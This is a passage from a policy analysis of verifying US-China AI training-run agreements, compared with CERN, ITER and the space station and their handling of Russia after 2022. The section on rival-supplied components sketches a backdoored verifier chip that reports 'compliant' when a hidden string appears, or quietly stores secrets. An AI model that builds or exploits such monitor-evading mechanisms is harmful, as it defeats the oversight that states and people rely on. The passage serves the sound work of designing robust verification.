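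This classification concerns the production of bomb material, which is not ITER's purpose, so ITER is probably an easier case. Its members mainly risk giving away industrial knowledge, and each can keep some of that at home because it orders its components from its own firms. On the invented scale, full access might do them 1 or 2 units of harm. Nuclear inspections are a better precedent for a verifier than ITER, because the inspectors had to find out whether states were breaking a promise.

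The space station is harder to classify, and it is the best example for defenders of the analogy. Vaynman and Volpe put space technology after 1970 in the dead zone, partly because of space stations. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. In 1982, the CIA thought the planned Mir station would give the Soviet military cover for research on anti-satellite weapons. Three attempts to limit such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the inspections required for such limits would reveal too much. Yet Russia joined the space station project within a decade.

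So rivals can build something together even in the dead zone. But the partners did not use the station to check each other's satellites. Each decided what to bring on board and could keep its secrets elsewhere, so access posed little security risk despite the technology. The owner of a data centre under inspection cannot choose what to reveal in this way, because the verifier has to cover whatever is already running there.

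Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because military and civilian systems will look alike from outside and AI will be part of so many products and weapons that access to one system may expose others. This forecast goes beyond their data, which leave out technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve it. They also suggest that states have had little to gain from limiting those technologies, which may not be true of advanced AI.

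Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, extends their scheme to each stage of AI development. He finds that compute is the most promising input for telling civilian from military purposes, although the same chips could model the climate or help plan a war.

How much access inspectors need to a data centre depends on the rule. If an agreement capped the size of all AI data centres, inspectors would not need to tell civilian from military ones, and satellites could do much of the monitoring. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, but this would have badly harmed the civilian economy. A rule on what data centres may compute avoids much of that harm, but the verifier has to look inside. A rule on declared training runs requires this access, so it stays in the dead zone unless somebody can make looking inside much safer.

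### Daley's feedback loop

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, also begins with declared training runs, with the United States and China as the two states. He argues that the difficulties of checking the declarations feed each other:

1. A state fears what its rival could infer from the monitoring data, so it supplies less.
2. With less data, the rival is less certain that the state is complying.
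3. Politicians and officials at home use the remaining uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the original fear.

AI makes the problem worse. A state can use the same methods to find a forbidden run and to infer a laboratory's schedule from routine records. Each state also has to consider what future systems will be able to extract from data its rival stores today. In the invented example, the harm to the prover's security from the device's reports could rise from 4 to 7 without any change to the device, and the agreement would no longer be safe for the prover. Vaynman (2021) warned in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that better monitoring technology doesn't always make arms control easier.

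Daley's remedy is "filterability", which develops the idea of demonstrable control over information in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. The monitoring system must be able to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state must be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on an inspector's promise to ignore secrets. Engineers would have to test how much secret information the rival could infer by asking many questions and combining the answers with other information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a cluster's traffic for later checks, which could be one component of such a system.

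The third step of the loop is the most likely to fail, because governments can decide to live with uncertainty. Early in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley observes that neither number came from science. The demands stopped rising, and later that year the two governments signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections. In the 1980s, the United States signed the missile treaty while accepting that the Soviet Union would be able to hide some violations.

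The first step isn't inevitable either. Soviet leaders came to believe their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and overruled them. Better analysis may even help. If it raised detection from scheduled visits from 60 to 85 per cent, and the security loss they cause from 2 to 4, the two states in the example could agree without any device. Daley is right that a stronger monitor can make agreement harder, but the result depends on whether the gain in detection outweighs the added security loss.

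Filterability has its own difficulties, because even a verifier that answers only yes or no reveals something each time. A series of answers about declared runs could show when a laboratory starts and finishes its experiments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a theoretical study of AI systems that question one another, finds that even accurate transcripts can together disclose a substantial amount. Ending the questioning early can also reveal information.

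Cryptographers have a stricter standard, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Ideally, checking the proof would also take much less work than repeating the computation. But *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites limits on reducing that work for computations that consult an outside source of answers, even when privacy isn't required.

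Because the inspected state has the right to see what the system collects, it may learn what the verifier looks for and how to avoid detection. Filterability also cannot restrict what intelligence agencies learn from satellites, job advertisements or chip purchases. Daley admits that nobody knows whether filterability would work against a hostile state, and he hopes only to slow the loop.

### What the models leave out

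Coe and Vaynman assume that the verifier responds when it detects cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The institute is a partisan in this debate, but the assumption is important. If only half of all detected violations led to a penalty, 90 per cent detection would deter no better than 45 per cent detection with a penalty every time. The response also has to come in time. As Daley says, a state has had no warning if it learns of a forbidden training run only after its rival has trained and copied the model.

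The basic model also has no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a few would make little difference, but that many would make an agreement harder to sustain, since a state might comply and still be punished. An AI judge will probably raise some false alarms. Coe and Vaynman also assume that each state knows how much access would endanger the other. Their account of Iraq shows how badly this assumption can fail, because senior American officials took Saddam's fear for his safety as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that refuses to let a verifier read its logs could face the same suspicion.

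Domestic politics is harder to fit into this theory. Coe and Vaynman think that domestic opponents are a serious obstacle mainly because the trade-off is severe. Daley, who draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, thinks they have more influence than that. Opponents of a test ban stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. If such arguments work whatever the security risk of access, a safer device may simply lead opponents to demand 95 per cent detection instead of 80.

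Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, raises the earlier question of whether adversaries want to negotiate at all. They may also want different things from an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as goals. A state that seeks advantage will favour a verifier that restricts it less than its rival, and the rival will notice this preference.

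The largest omission from Coe and Vaynman's model may be the hope of a lasting lead in AI. In the model, states can agree to limit even a decisive weapon if monitoring doesn't reduce their security, because both save the expense of arming. But a state that gives up advanced AI also loses the benefits that Goldstein and Salib describe. Daley therefore limits his case to rivals who don't expect a small lead to become permanent, and he accepts that a leader who did expect this would have no reason to join.

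In theory, the state that is behind could offer concessions in return, but the two states would have to agree on what the lead was worth. The temptation to cheat would also grow. If the gain from undetected cheating in the invented example rose from 40 units to 190, the verifier would need 95 per cent detection, and the device that had made an agreement possible with 90 per cent would no longer be enough.

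## What the founding treaties say about publication, military use and protected data

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, states readily allow access when it does little harm to their security. The founding treaties of CERN, the space station and ITER show how their members limited that harm. CERN's founders picked a subject with few military secrets, the station's partners kept control of their own modules, and ITER's members kept the know-how they already had. None of the three treaties lets members examine what another member does in its own laboratories and military sites, where an AI verifier would have to look.

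### The clauses side by side

The table compares CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the 1998 space station agreement (from the Government of Canada's copy), and the 2006 ITER agreement (from the Official Journal of the European Union). The station's rules on data come from *Article 19 Exchange of Data and Goods*, the Japanese space agency JAXA's copy of that article.

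| | CERN | Space station | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | No work for military requirements (Article II) | Peaceful purposes, with each partner judging the use of its own element (Articles 1 and 9) | Peaceful purposes for everything that members make or receive under the agreement (Article 20) |
| Results and data | CERN must publish its results or make them generally available (Article II) | Partners exchange the data that the joint work needs (Article 19) | Publication after a delay that allows time to protect inventions (Article 10) |
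| Secrets | A member may withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its security (Article III) | Classified data moves only if both sides agree (Article 19) | Members keep their earlier know-how and mark any confidential information they hand over (Annex I) |
| What members supply | Money, in proportion to national income (Article VII) | Modules that they own and keep running (Articles 6 and 10) | Components, staff and money (Article 8) |
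| Members' separate work | CERN tries not to duplicate it (Article II) | The agreement leaves it alone (Article 2) | The agreement leaves it alone (Article 20) |

CERN's ban on military work applies to the organisation, which "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". This wording was already in the original convention, before the amendments that took effect in 1971 (FCDO 1960, a British government copy). The article doesn't stop a member government from using CERN's published results in a weapons programme. ITER's ban also binds its members, who may not pass on anything they receive under the agreement for use in nuclear weapons or for any other non-peaceful purpose.

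The space station's rule is weaker. Article 3 of the treaty defines three terms, but not "peaceful purposes". According to JAXA's *Article 9 Utilization*, the partner that provides an element, such as a laboratory module, decides whether a planned use of it is peaceful. Its judgement would stand even if the other partners suspected that an experiment in the module was military. The one exception is that a partner cannot invoke the rule to stop another from using resources, such as electricity, that come from the station's infrastructure.

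Letting each partner judge its own experiments works on a space station because the others have little to fear from an experiment they can't inspect. In an AI agreement, the same rule would let each government decide whether its own training runs were within the limit, leaving a verifier nothing to do.

Even CERN's convention has an exception for secrets. Under Article III, members help people and technical information move between them, but each member may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its security interests. CERN's openness therefore covers what CERN discovers, and a government with a nuclear weapons programme could join without revealing anything about that programme.

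### Why CERN could publish its results

Nuclear physics was a sensitive subject in the early 1950s. Reactors can produce plutonium for bombs, and governments guarded what they knew about them. CERN's founders avoided this problem through Article II, which confines its laboratories to particle accelerators, the equipment around them and the buildings that house them.

Konrad Seifert argues in an essay about CERN's origins that the United States had security reasons for supporting the laboratory. In his account, the American physicist Isidor Rabi, who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, heard about Italian plans for a shared accelerator and saw a chance to stabilise Europe in America's interest. France wanted to become a nuclear power, and the Americans wanted to delay this while bringing West Germany into European cooperation. They worried less about giving away nuclear secrets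 because the Soviet Union was already making progress towards a bomb. A large laboratory without test reactors would slow the spread of nuclear weapons and produce science that American researchers could use. In June 1950, Rabi proposed a resolution supporting regional research laboratories at a UNESCO conference in Florence.

Seifert labels his essay "~propaganda" and describes it as a patchwork of inferences from about twenty hours of research. He lists his main sources together, so it is hard to tell which one supports which claim. The convention shows that CERN's founders planned accelerators and no reactors, but not why. In a comment on the essay, a reader suggests a simpler reason, that Germany and Italy could take part only if reactors were excluded. Seifert also guesses, without giving a calculation, that behind-the-scenes American support may have delayed French nuclear weapons by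 two to ten years.

His account is compatible with the one in *High Modernity in Geneva*, which stresses Europe's shortage of money and its wish for unity, because Europeans and Americans could want the same laboratory for different reasons. Some of the scientists also wanted openness for its own sake. Seifert gives most of the credit for CERN to the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who turned down a professorship in Chicago in 1946 because the secrecy around Enrico Fermi's work there shocked him. Amaldi believed real science had to be done without military involvement.

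If Seifert is right about the Americans, CERN had a security purpose from the start, which makes the contrast between low-stakes science and a high-stakes verifier less sharp. But CERN could serve that purpose without handling any secrets, because it only had to give physicists something better to work on than bombs. A joint laboratory for AI safety research might do the same for AI researchers. A verifier, though, has to examine whatever the agreement restricts, even when that is secret.

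### Components from a rival

CERN's members contribute money, so CERN can choose its suppliers, whereas ITER's members mostly contribute in kind. Under Article 8 of the ITER agreement, the components they deliver must meet agreed technical specifications, and they may also lend staff. The ITER Organization assembles the machine, and its Director-General must ensure that the components are good enough and fit for use. The Organization also runs a field team in each member's territory.

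These checks suit a fusion reactor because every member wants each component to work. A member that delivers a bad magnet damages a machine it is paying for and delays results it wants. Engineers can also measure a magnet's field and strength, so they will find most faults before the machine starts or soon after. Under these conditions, letting a rival make a part saves money.

A state that supplies parts for a verifier could gain from a fault in them. Suppose one state supplies the processors and designs them to return a verdict of "compliant" whenever a particular string of numbers appears in a training log. The processors would pass every test that did not include that string. The supplier would also have reason to make them fast and reliable, so that nobody wanted to replace them. A different hidden function could store the other state's secrets for someone to collect later. ITER's inspectors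 check whether a component meets its specification, but a verifier's inspectors would also have to show that it does nothing else.

Article 14 of the ITER agreement comes closest to a sabotage clause. It requires the ITER Organization to follow the host country's law on subjects that include nuclear safety and "protection from acts of malevolence". France is the host country, and decisions on these subjects need the consent of Euratom, the European member. This is reasonable for a reactor, but if a verifier stood in one of two rival states, the other would have to rely on the host state's police and courts to protect the machine from that state itself.

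The two states could each build a complete verifier and act only on findings that both machines reported. This would make it harder for one state to invent a violation, but a state could block any finding against itself by rigging its own machine. If the machines disagreed, nobody would know which one was faulty. Each state would also have to feed its secrets into a machine that its rival had built. Alternatively, the states could buy everything from neutral countries, but few companies make advanced chips, and each state would worry about its rival's influence over them. Either option would give up most of the savings that make in-kind contributions attractive.

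### What ITER's members and the station's partners keep secret

An annex to the ITER agreement distinguishes inventions made during the project from earlier ones. A member that invents something while making its components keeps the rights, but must license the invention free of charge to the others for publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them a licence for commercial fusion on terms at least as good as anyone else gets. Earlier inventions remain their owner's property. If ITER depends on them, the other members also receive a free research licence, but it does not cover trade secrets.

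Some components won't work or can't be repaired without a trade secret. The ITER Organization may use such a secret free of charge for the purposes listed in the annex, such as running the machine, repairing a part or satisfying safety regulators. The other members don't receive it automatically. The owner has to do its best to sell them either a licence or the finished part, so a member could obtain a rival's component without learning how to make it.

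A verifier needs a similar arrangement, in which a common body learns something that the rival doesn't. To protect the secret, ITER forbids its staff to take instructions from any government, as CERN does, and the ITER Organization pays compensation if it misuses confidential information. A company can put a price on a stolen manufacturing method, but no payment would restore a state's security after its rival had copied its most advanced model. The rule on staff would also be weak protection, because one engineer secretly working for a government could do that much damage.

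The space station agreement provides better evidence that rivals can cooperate while keeping secrets. Supporters of the analogy can point out that the United States and Russia agreed on detailed rules for sensitive data within a decade of the Cold War. People sometimes summarise these rules by saying that the partners exchange interfaces and keep their designs. JAXA's text of Article 19 is a little more generous than that:

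1. Partners normally share data on interfaces, integration and safety without restriction. An interface is the point where two elements meet, so this would include such things as the dimensions of a docking port or the voltage of a cable.
2. If the same purposes require detailed design or manufacturing data, or the software that goes with it, the partner hands this over too. It may mark the material as subject to export controls or as commercially confidential, and the recipient may then use it only for the station.
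3. Classified data moves only if both sides agree. The supplier may first demand a security agreement, and the recipient must protect the data at least as well as the supplier does.

No partner has to make a transfer that would break its own national laws. Partners that carry one another's data over their communication systems must respect the confidentiality of that data. A partner that leaves must normally still protect the data it has already received.

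Much of this could apply to a verifier. Two states could agree on a standard connection between their data centres and the verifier, including the format of the records that pass through it, without sharing the design of anything behind the connection. The rules on marking would help with ordinary trade secrets, such as how a firm makes its cooling equipment, but less with the verifier's own parts, because each state will want to know exactly how its rival made them.

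The station's approach fails when the verifier has to judge what the other side is doing behind the connection. To attach its own module and run its experiments, a partner mostly needs to know the shape and voltage of the neighbouring module, and it can do both without knowing what its neighbour is studying. To check the declared training run, the second state needs to know what ten thousand chips were computing for three months. Records in the right format don't establish this, since the first state could have written them to match its declaration.

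Defenders of the analogy could answer that the station's partners do look inside one another's equipment when safety depends on it. Article 19 allows partners to transfer detailed designs and even software for that purpose, and secret AI development could endanger both states much as a fire in one module would endanger the whole crew. This is a fair point, and it suggests that a verifier's right to look should extend as far as the shared danger.

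But a partner is obliged to transfer data only if both sides consider the transfer necessary, so it can refuse by saying that the transfer isn't. On the station, a partner has little reason to refuse, because its own astronauts would also be in danger. A state that is secretly breaking an AI agreement expects to gain from the secrecy, so it would insist that the other side didn't need the data.

### Clauses that a verifier's charter would need

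The treaties' provisions on management, use and data contain no equivalent of several clauses that a verifier would need:

- **Access to members' own sites.** The charter would have to list the data centres and records that the verifier may examine, including military ones. The station and ITER agreements expressly leave members' independent activities alone.
- **Precedence over national secrecy and export laws.** Both agreements let these laws override a duty to share. If a verifier's charter did so too, a government could end an inspection by changing its own law.
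- **A verdict that neither state can block.** CERN can expel a member that breaks its obligations by a two-thirds vote, but two states can't outvote each other. Unanimity, which ITER requires for its most important decisions, would give the accused a veto. The states would have to agree in advance what evidence counts as a violation.
- **Limits on what the verifier reports.** To achieve what Daley calls filterability, the charter would have to set what the verifier may report, to whom and how often, and when it must erase the records it has read.
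- **Examination of every component.** Each state would need the right to take parts at random, test them until they break and reject any that it doubts. This would sometimes override the protection that ITER gives to trade secrets.
- **Joint control over changes.** Neither state should be able to update or retrain the system alone. But ITER's method of amending its agreement, which requires every party to ratify, would be far too slow for a software repair.
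- **Short deadlines for disputes and departures.** When ITER's members ask for mediation, the mediator has up to 30 days to call a meeting and another 60 to finish. A three-month training run could be over by then, and the mediator can only recommend a solution. A member's withdrawal from ITER takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice. A verifier's charter would have to settle whether the limits on AI still apply during such a period, and what happens to the departing state's secrets.

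Engineers could draft much of the text on components, updates and reports. The clauses on access and national law are harder because governments would have to give up powers they carefully kept in these treaties. Some have given up such powers under nuclear inspection agreements, which could serve as a model.

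## What happened to the three facilities when partners became adversaries

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it was an observer at CERN, a member of ITER and a partner in the International Space Station. CERN cut its ties with Russian institutes, ITER kept Russia as a full member, and Russians and Americans kept living together on the station. The difference had more to do with what each facility would have lost without Russia, and whether its rules let anyone end Russia's participation. Opinions of the war explain the difference less well, because many of the same European governments take part in all three.

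### CERN cuts its ties

CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022. In June it said it intended to end its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus when they expired. Such agreements normally last five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice. The Council decided in December 2023 to let them lapse, and cooperation ended with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024. CERN (2023) said it would keep working with Russian and Belarusian scientists affiliated with institutes in other countries.

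About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). They included several hundred from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international laboratory at Dubna, north of Moscow. The day before the agreement with Russia expired, Bluewin's *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) reported that fewer than 350 were still attached to a Russian institute, most of them living outside Geneva. About 90 people had found posts in Europe or the United States that let them stay. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

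CERN lost little money when it ended cooperation with Russia. Russia had paid about 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, or 4.5 per cent of the cost of running the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, according to an agency report in The Moscow Times (2024). It had also promised contributions to the collider's upgrade, worth 40 million francs according to that report and 50 million according to Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research. CERN's whole budget in 2023 was 1.3 billion francs. Russia had never been a member, so it paid nothing towards that budget and had no vote, according to The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus*. CERN and its members agreed to cover the gap and expected no delay to the upgrade.

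Expertise was harder to replace. Russian institutes had helped design, build and run ATLAS, one of the collider's main detectors, and the experiment's other members had to learn the institutes' tasks. Mnich thought the handover had mostly succeeded, with possible exceptions "where science will suffer". Heise's *CERN* reports that Günther Dissertori, a particle physicist and the rector of ETH Zurich, feared a larger loss of know-how. CERN at least had nearly three years between the first suspension and the final break.

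Physicists at CERN disagreed about the decision. Those in favour pointed out that Russian scientific institutes had publicly supported the war. Hannes Jung, a retired physicist from the German laboratory DESY, helped set up a forum called Science4Peace to argue that CERN's purpose was cooperation across borders. His colleague Sasha Glazov, who comes from Dubna, warned that young Russians shut out of CERN might turn to China or put their skills to military use. Six states, including Italy and Switzerland, reportedly abstained in the Council vote. The disagreement was about what CERN ought to do, and hardly anyone suggested that it couldn't run its machines without Russia.

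### The exception at Dubna

CERN has collaborated with JINR since 1957 and kept its agreement with the institute. JINR has 16 member countries, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia, so it is legally an international organisation. But nearly 80 per cent of its budget and 93 per cent of its employees come from Russia, according to figures the physicist Tetiana Hryn'ova gave Physics Today.

The Council also came close to ending this agreement. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), which republished an investigation by the outlet T-invariant, reports that in June 2024 thirteen of the 23 member states voted to end it, three short of the required two-thirds. CERN doesn't publish its votes, so these numbers rest on T-invariant's sources. The agreement remained in force, as did restrictions from March 2022 that allowed existing work to continue but excluded new projects and new people from JINR.

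Before the vote, Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's representative to the CERN Council, warned that Russian spies could use JINR as a back door to the latest science. CERN's press office replied that the laboratory was peaceful and transparent. That answer is reasonable for an organisation that publishes its results, but the operators of a verifier that held military records could not give it.

The more serious accusation, made by Hryn'ova (2026) in *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*, is that JINR shares training programmes and development projects with arms manufacturers in Dubna. Raduga, the bureau that designs the Kh-101 cruise missile, is across the river from the institute. Ukraine sanctioned JINR in August 2025, although the institute's charter reserves its results for peaceful purposes. Hryn'ova, who is Ukrainian and works on ATLAS, had campaigned against the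 agreement. She relies mainly on published research plans, institutional news and sanctions lists. These are good evidence of who worked with whom, but much weaker evidence for her claim that this cooperation made rapid improvements in Russian missiles possible.

JINR might have given Russian physicists a neutral way back to CERN, but Mikhail Kovalchuk, who runs the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's main nuclear research centre, forbade his staff to use it. He called the break with CERN a gift because it would bring trained people home. In February 2026 the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences told RIA Novosti (2026) that a programme to employ the returning physicists would begin that year and they could work on Russia's own large machines. JINR's 2026 research plan still includes joint projects with CERN.

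JINR had sixteen member states, but Ukraine did not accept that it was independent of Russia, because Russia supplied most of the money and nearly all the staff. Proposals to have a neutral international body run a verifier would face the same difficulty.

### ITER keeps Russia

ITER began as a project between adversaries. American, European, Japanese and Soviet physicists were already designing reactors together in a workshop that ran from 1979 to 1988, according to *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D* in Issues in Science and Technology. At their 1985 Geneva summit, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev gave political support to the idea of a joint machine. Michael Roberts, then an American fusion official, recalls in ITER's *Michael Roberts* hearing that Reagan liked the idea of American and Soviet engineers living and working together.

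Money was another reason. By 1987 the American fusion programme's inflation-adjusted funding was about half what it had been a decade earlier. *Starpower*, a 1987 Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress, concluded that the United States could still reach its research goals with a moderate funding increase if it collaborated much more closely with other countries, possibly including the Soviet Union. The historian Patrick McCray traces the project's origins to this mixture of finance and politics in *A (Con)Fusion of Money and Politics* (2014).

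Some American officials, particularly in the Department of Defense, worried that Soviet engineers would acquire Western technology with military uses through ITER. A fusion reactor needs advanced magnets, materials and electronics, and Western governments were then coordinating strict controls on high-technology exports to the Soviet bloc. The four partners limited the first stage, from 1988 to 1990, to a conceptual design and did not commit to building anything. Detailed engineering began in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. ITER's founders therefore never had to settle how much equipment and knowledge they would share with a Cold War enemy.

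The United States was the first partner to leave, withdrawing in 1999 after Congress lost patience with the cost. Europe, Japan and Russia carried on and finished a smaller, cheaper design in 2001. President George W. Bush brought the United States back into the negotiations in 2003, and it signed the treaty in 2006. The fusion experiment survived for several years without its richest partner because the remaining members still wanted to build the same machine.

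Russia's position after 2022 was stronger, because it was making parts that the others needed. One was a ring-shaped magnet, nine metres wide, for the top of the ITER reactor. Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* reported that the magnet was due in the spring of 2022 and that the European Union had explicitly exempted ITER from its sanctions. The magnet left Russia on 1 November, according to Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022). It was at least a few months late, although the war had disrupted transport and payments. *Russia Delivers Key Equipment for the ITER International Fusion Reactor*, from the Russian nuclear industry publication Atom Media, nevertheless claims that the country delivers on time. Russia has to provide 25 systems in all, and some are still in production.

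The treaty also protects Russia's place, because it contains no procedure for expelling a member. In *Russia’s involvement in ITER* (2025), a parliamentary question to the European Commission, MEP Teodorescu Måwe called Russia's membership deeply problematic but accepted that excluding one party would endanger the whole project. Energy commissioner Dan Jørgensen replied that a member could leave only by its own choice, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. Ukrainian critics find this intolerable. European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) argues that Russia has even strengthened its role as a supplier of critical parts and that ITER has become a loophole in the sanctions.

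Relations were closer still by the summer of 2026. On 4 June, Kovalchuk, who had welcomed the break with CERN, signed an agreement between the Kurchatov Institute and ITER on joint research and the training of young scientists (ITER, 2026). Six weeks later Russia's science minister toured the site with the director of JINR and complimented the project as "a unique space of trust", according to ITER. In September, Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) described the relationship as a dilemma for Brussels, which now treats fusion as a strategic priority while relying on Russian expertise.

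ITER supports the case for a verifier better than CERN does. Under the ITER agreement, a hostile majority can't expel a member, and the agreement stayed in force through a war. A state would want that protection before agreeing to be checked by a joint machine. But Russia's place at ITER is secure partly because it supplies components that nobody else could quickly replace. In a verifier, a component that only the rival can make is also the best place for the rival to hide a function.

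### The space station's two halves

When the United States brought Russia into the space station in 1993, it hoped to keep Russian rocket engineers employed on peaceful work and to discourage Moscow from selling missile technology abroad. The station's design then made each side rely on the other.

The International Space Station flies through the thin outer edge of the atmosphere, which slowly drags it down. Engines on the Russian segment and on docked Russian cargo ships push the station back up. The American segment's solar arrays generate most of the electricity and supply some of it to the Russian modules. American gyroscopes keep the station pointing the right way, but when they reach their limit, Russian thrusters have to take over while the gyroscopes reset. If the two segments separated, the American one would need another way to stay in orbit, and the Russian one would be short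 of power.

This arrangement worried the Americans from the start. Russia's Zvezda module, which contained living quarters and engines, reached orbit in July 2000, about two years late. NASA had meanwhile paid the US Naval Research Laboratory to prepare a substitute that could keep the station in orbit, but the substitute never flew.

Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, used the dependence as a threat on the day of the invasion. He responded to new American sanctions by asking on Twitter who would keep the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation stopped. In March 2022 a Russian video depicted cosmonauts leaving the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei behind and detaching their segment. Vande Hei returned as planned on 30 March, in a Russian capsule with two cosmonauts.

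On 15 July, the day Vladimir Putin dismissed Rogozin, NASA and Roscosmos announced an exchange of seats. Frank Rubio, an American, flew on a Russian Soyuz that September, and the cosmonaut Anna Kikina flew on an American Dragon in October. Neither agency paid the other. The exchange was meant to ensure that if one country had to ground its spacecraft, the other's would still bring up someone trained to run each segment of the station. When Rubio's Soyuz leaked coolant in December, NASA fitted a place for him in the docked Dragon in case of an emergency, and Russia sent up an empty Soyuz to replace the damaged one. The exchanges continued, and the American Chris Williams left for the station on a Soyuz in November 2025.

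Rogozin's successor, Yuri Borisov, told Putin in July 2022 that Russia would leave the project after 2024, but it stayed. NASA announced in April 2023 that Russia had agreed to continue until at least 2028, while the United States, Japan, Canada and the participating European states had committed to 2030. After that, NASA plans to bring the station down with a vehicle it ordered from SpaceX in 2024.

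The Americans have reduced their reliance on Russia. Between the Shuttle's retirement in 2011 and the first crewed Dragon flight in 2020, their astronauts could reach the station only by Soyuz. American ships have also raised the station's orbit, a Cygnus cargo ship in June 2022 and a Dragon in November 2024. These ships have not fully replaced the Russian engines, but they make a threat like Rogozin's less frightening.

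### China, which never joined

Russia was already part of the station when relations broke down, but American law made it very hard for China to start cooperating with NASA. Congress first passed the Wolf Amendment in 2011 and has renewed it in its annual spending laws. It bars NASA, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and, in recent versions, the National Space Council from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorises it. Under later versions, an agency can also go ahead if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the activity won't pass on technology with security or economic implications and won't knowingly involve officials responsible for human rights abuses.

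The law doesn't mention the space station or prohibit multilateral projects as such, but working on the station would require extensive direct contact between NASA and its Chinese counterpart. China instead built its own station, Tiangong, launching the first module in April 2021 and the third in October 2022.

An early dispute over the amendment bears directly on arms control. In May 2011, officials from the White House science office took part in a dialogue with China on innovation policy, at a cost of about $3,500. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that this broke the law. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not stop the President from using his chosen officials to conduct diplomacy. The two governments could try to avoid the problem by making agencies that the amendment doesn't name responsible for a verifier. But Congress would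 probably still take an interest in a shared computer holding military records, given that $3,500 worth of meetings led to a constitutional dispute.

### When the missing partner is the one under inspection

CERN lost some money and expertise when it ended its work with Russia, but the collider still produced data. If the United States and China built a verifier and China then withdrew, the machine might still work, but it could read only American records, which the American government already knows. Suspending China for bad behaviour would have the same effect, so the penalty that CERN used would give a cheating state the privacy it wanted.

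An agreement with many members would be less fragile, since the verifier could keep checking the others if one left. IAEA nuclear inspectors kept working in other countries after North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002. Other governments could also tell from the expulsion that something was wrong. However, the agency could no longer monitor North Korea's main nuclear site, and the country tested a bomb in October 2006, almost four years later. A three-month training run would give other states far less time to respond.

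The policy researchers Lynn and Salzman draw a more hopeful lesson from CERN. They argue that it has learned to bring together scientists from countries with competing national agendas, and they want similar organisations for problems including AI. They credit its ban on military technology and its rule that scientists make most project decisions. These rules probably did help CERN through the Cold War. But they didn't protect Russian institutes once member governments decided that the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with particle physics, mattered more than the collaboration.

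At ITER and on the space station, governments kept a useful project separate from a quarrel about something else. Russia could send a magnet to France while bombing Ukrainian cities because the magnet had no bearing on the war. A verifier would deal with the rivalry itself, so if the two governments fell out over secret AI development, they could not keep the verifier separate from the dispute.

The choice of cases also makes cooperation look more durable than it is. People cite CERN, ITER and the space station because they exist and are famous. In March 2022 the European Space Agency suspended a Mars mission that was due to launch that September on a Russian rocket, with a Russian platform to land its rover. It later ended the partnership and had to find new partners to replace the Russian parts. People don't cite that mission as a model for AI, and projects that governments abandoned at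 the planning stage are even harder to find. We can conclude from the three surviving projects that hostile states can sometimes keep a project going, but not how often they do.

The most severe strain on all three facilities came from the same war, with Russia on one side and mostly the same Western governments on the other, so they don't count as three separate tests. None has been through a serious break between the United States and China, the pair that most AI proposals are designed for.

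### Could a verifier make its owners depend on each other?

The space station is the best evidence that a shared facility can survive hostility between its partners, because they kept working together despite strong political reasons to leave. A useful question is whether engineers could design a verifier that rival states would also keep running together.

The two states could easily make it impossible for either to operate the verifier alone. For example, each could hold half of a cryptographic key, and both halves would be needed to start the verifier or change its software. This would meet the requirement of shared control, but it would also let an accused state stop an inspection by withholding its half. A treaty could discourage this by releasing the other state from its own limits if a half was missing for, say, three days. The state that refused would then face a renewed arms race,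 but if it was already cheating, it might have decided that it could win one. Russia, by contrast, had no way to win by letting the space station fall.

A stronger arrangement would attach the verifier to something both states wanted. The same joint site might supply computing power for medical research, or the laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose, and cut off any state that refused inspection. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a state would gain 15 units by leaving the agreement but lose shared services worth 20, so it stays. If it then built a domestic substitute that replaced 12 of the 20, it would lose only 8 by leaving, and would have reason to leave.

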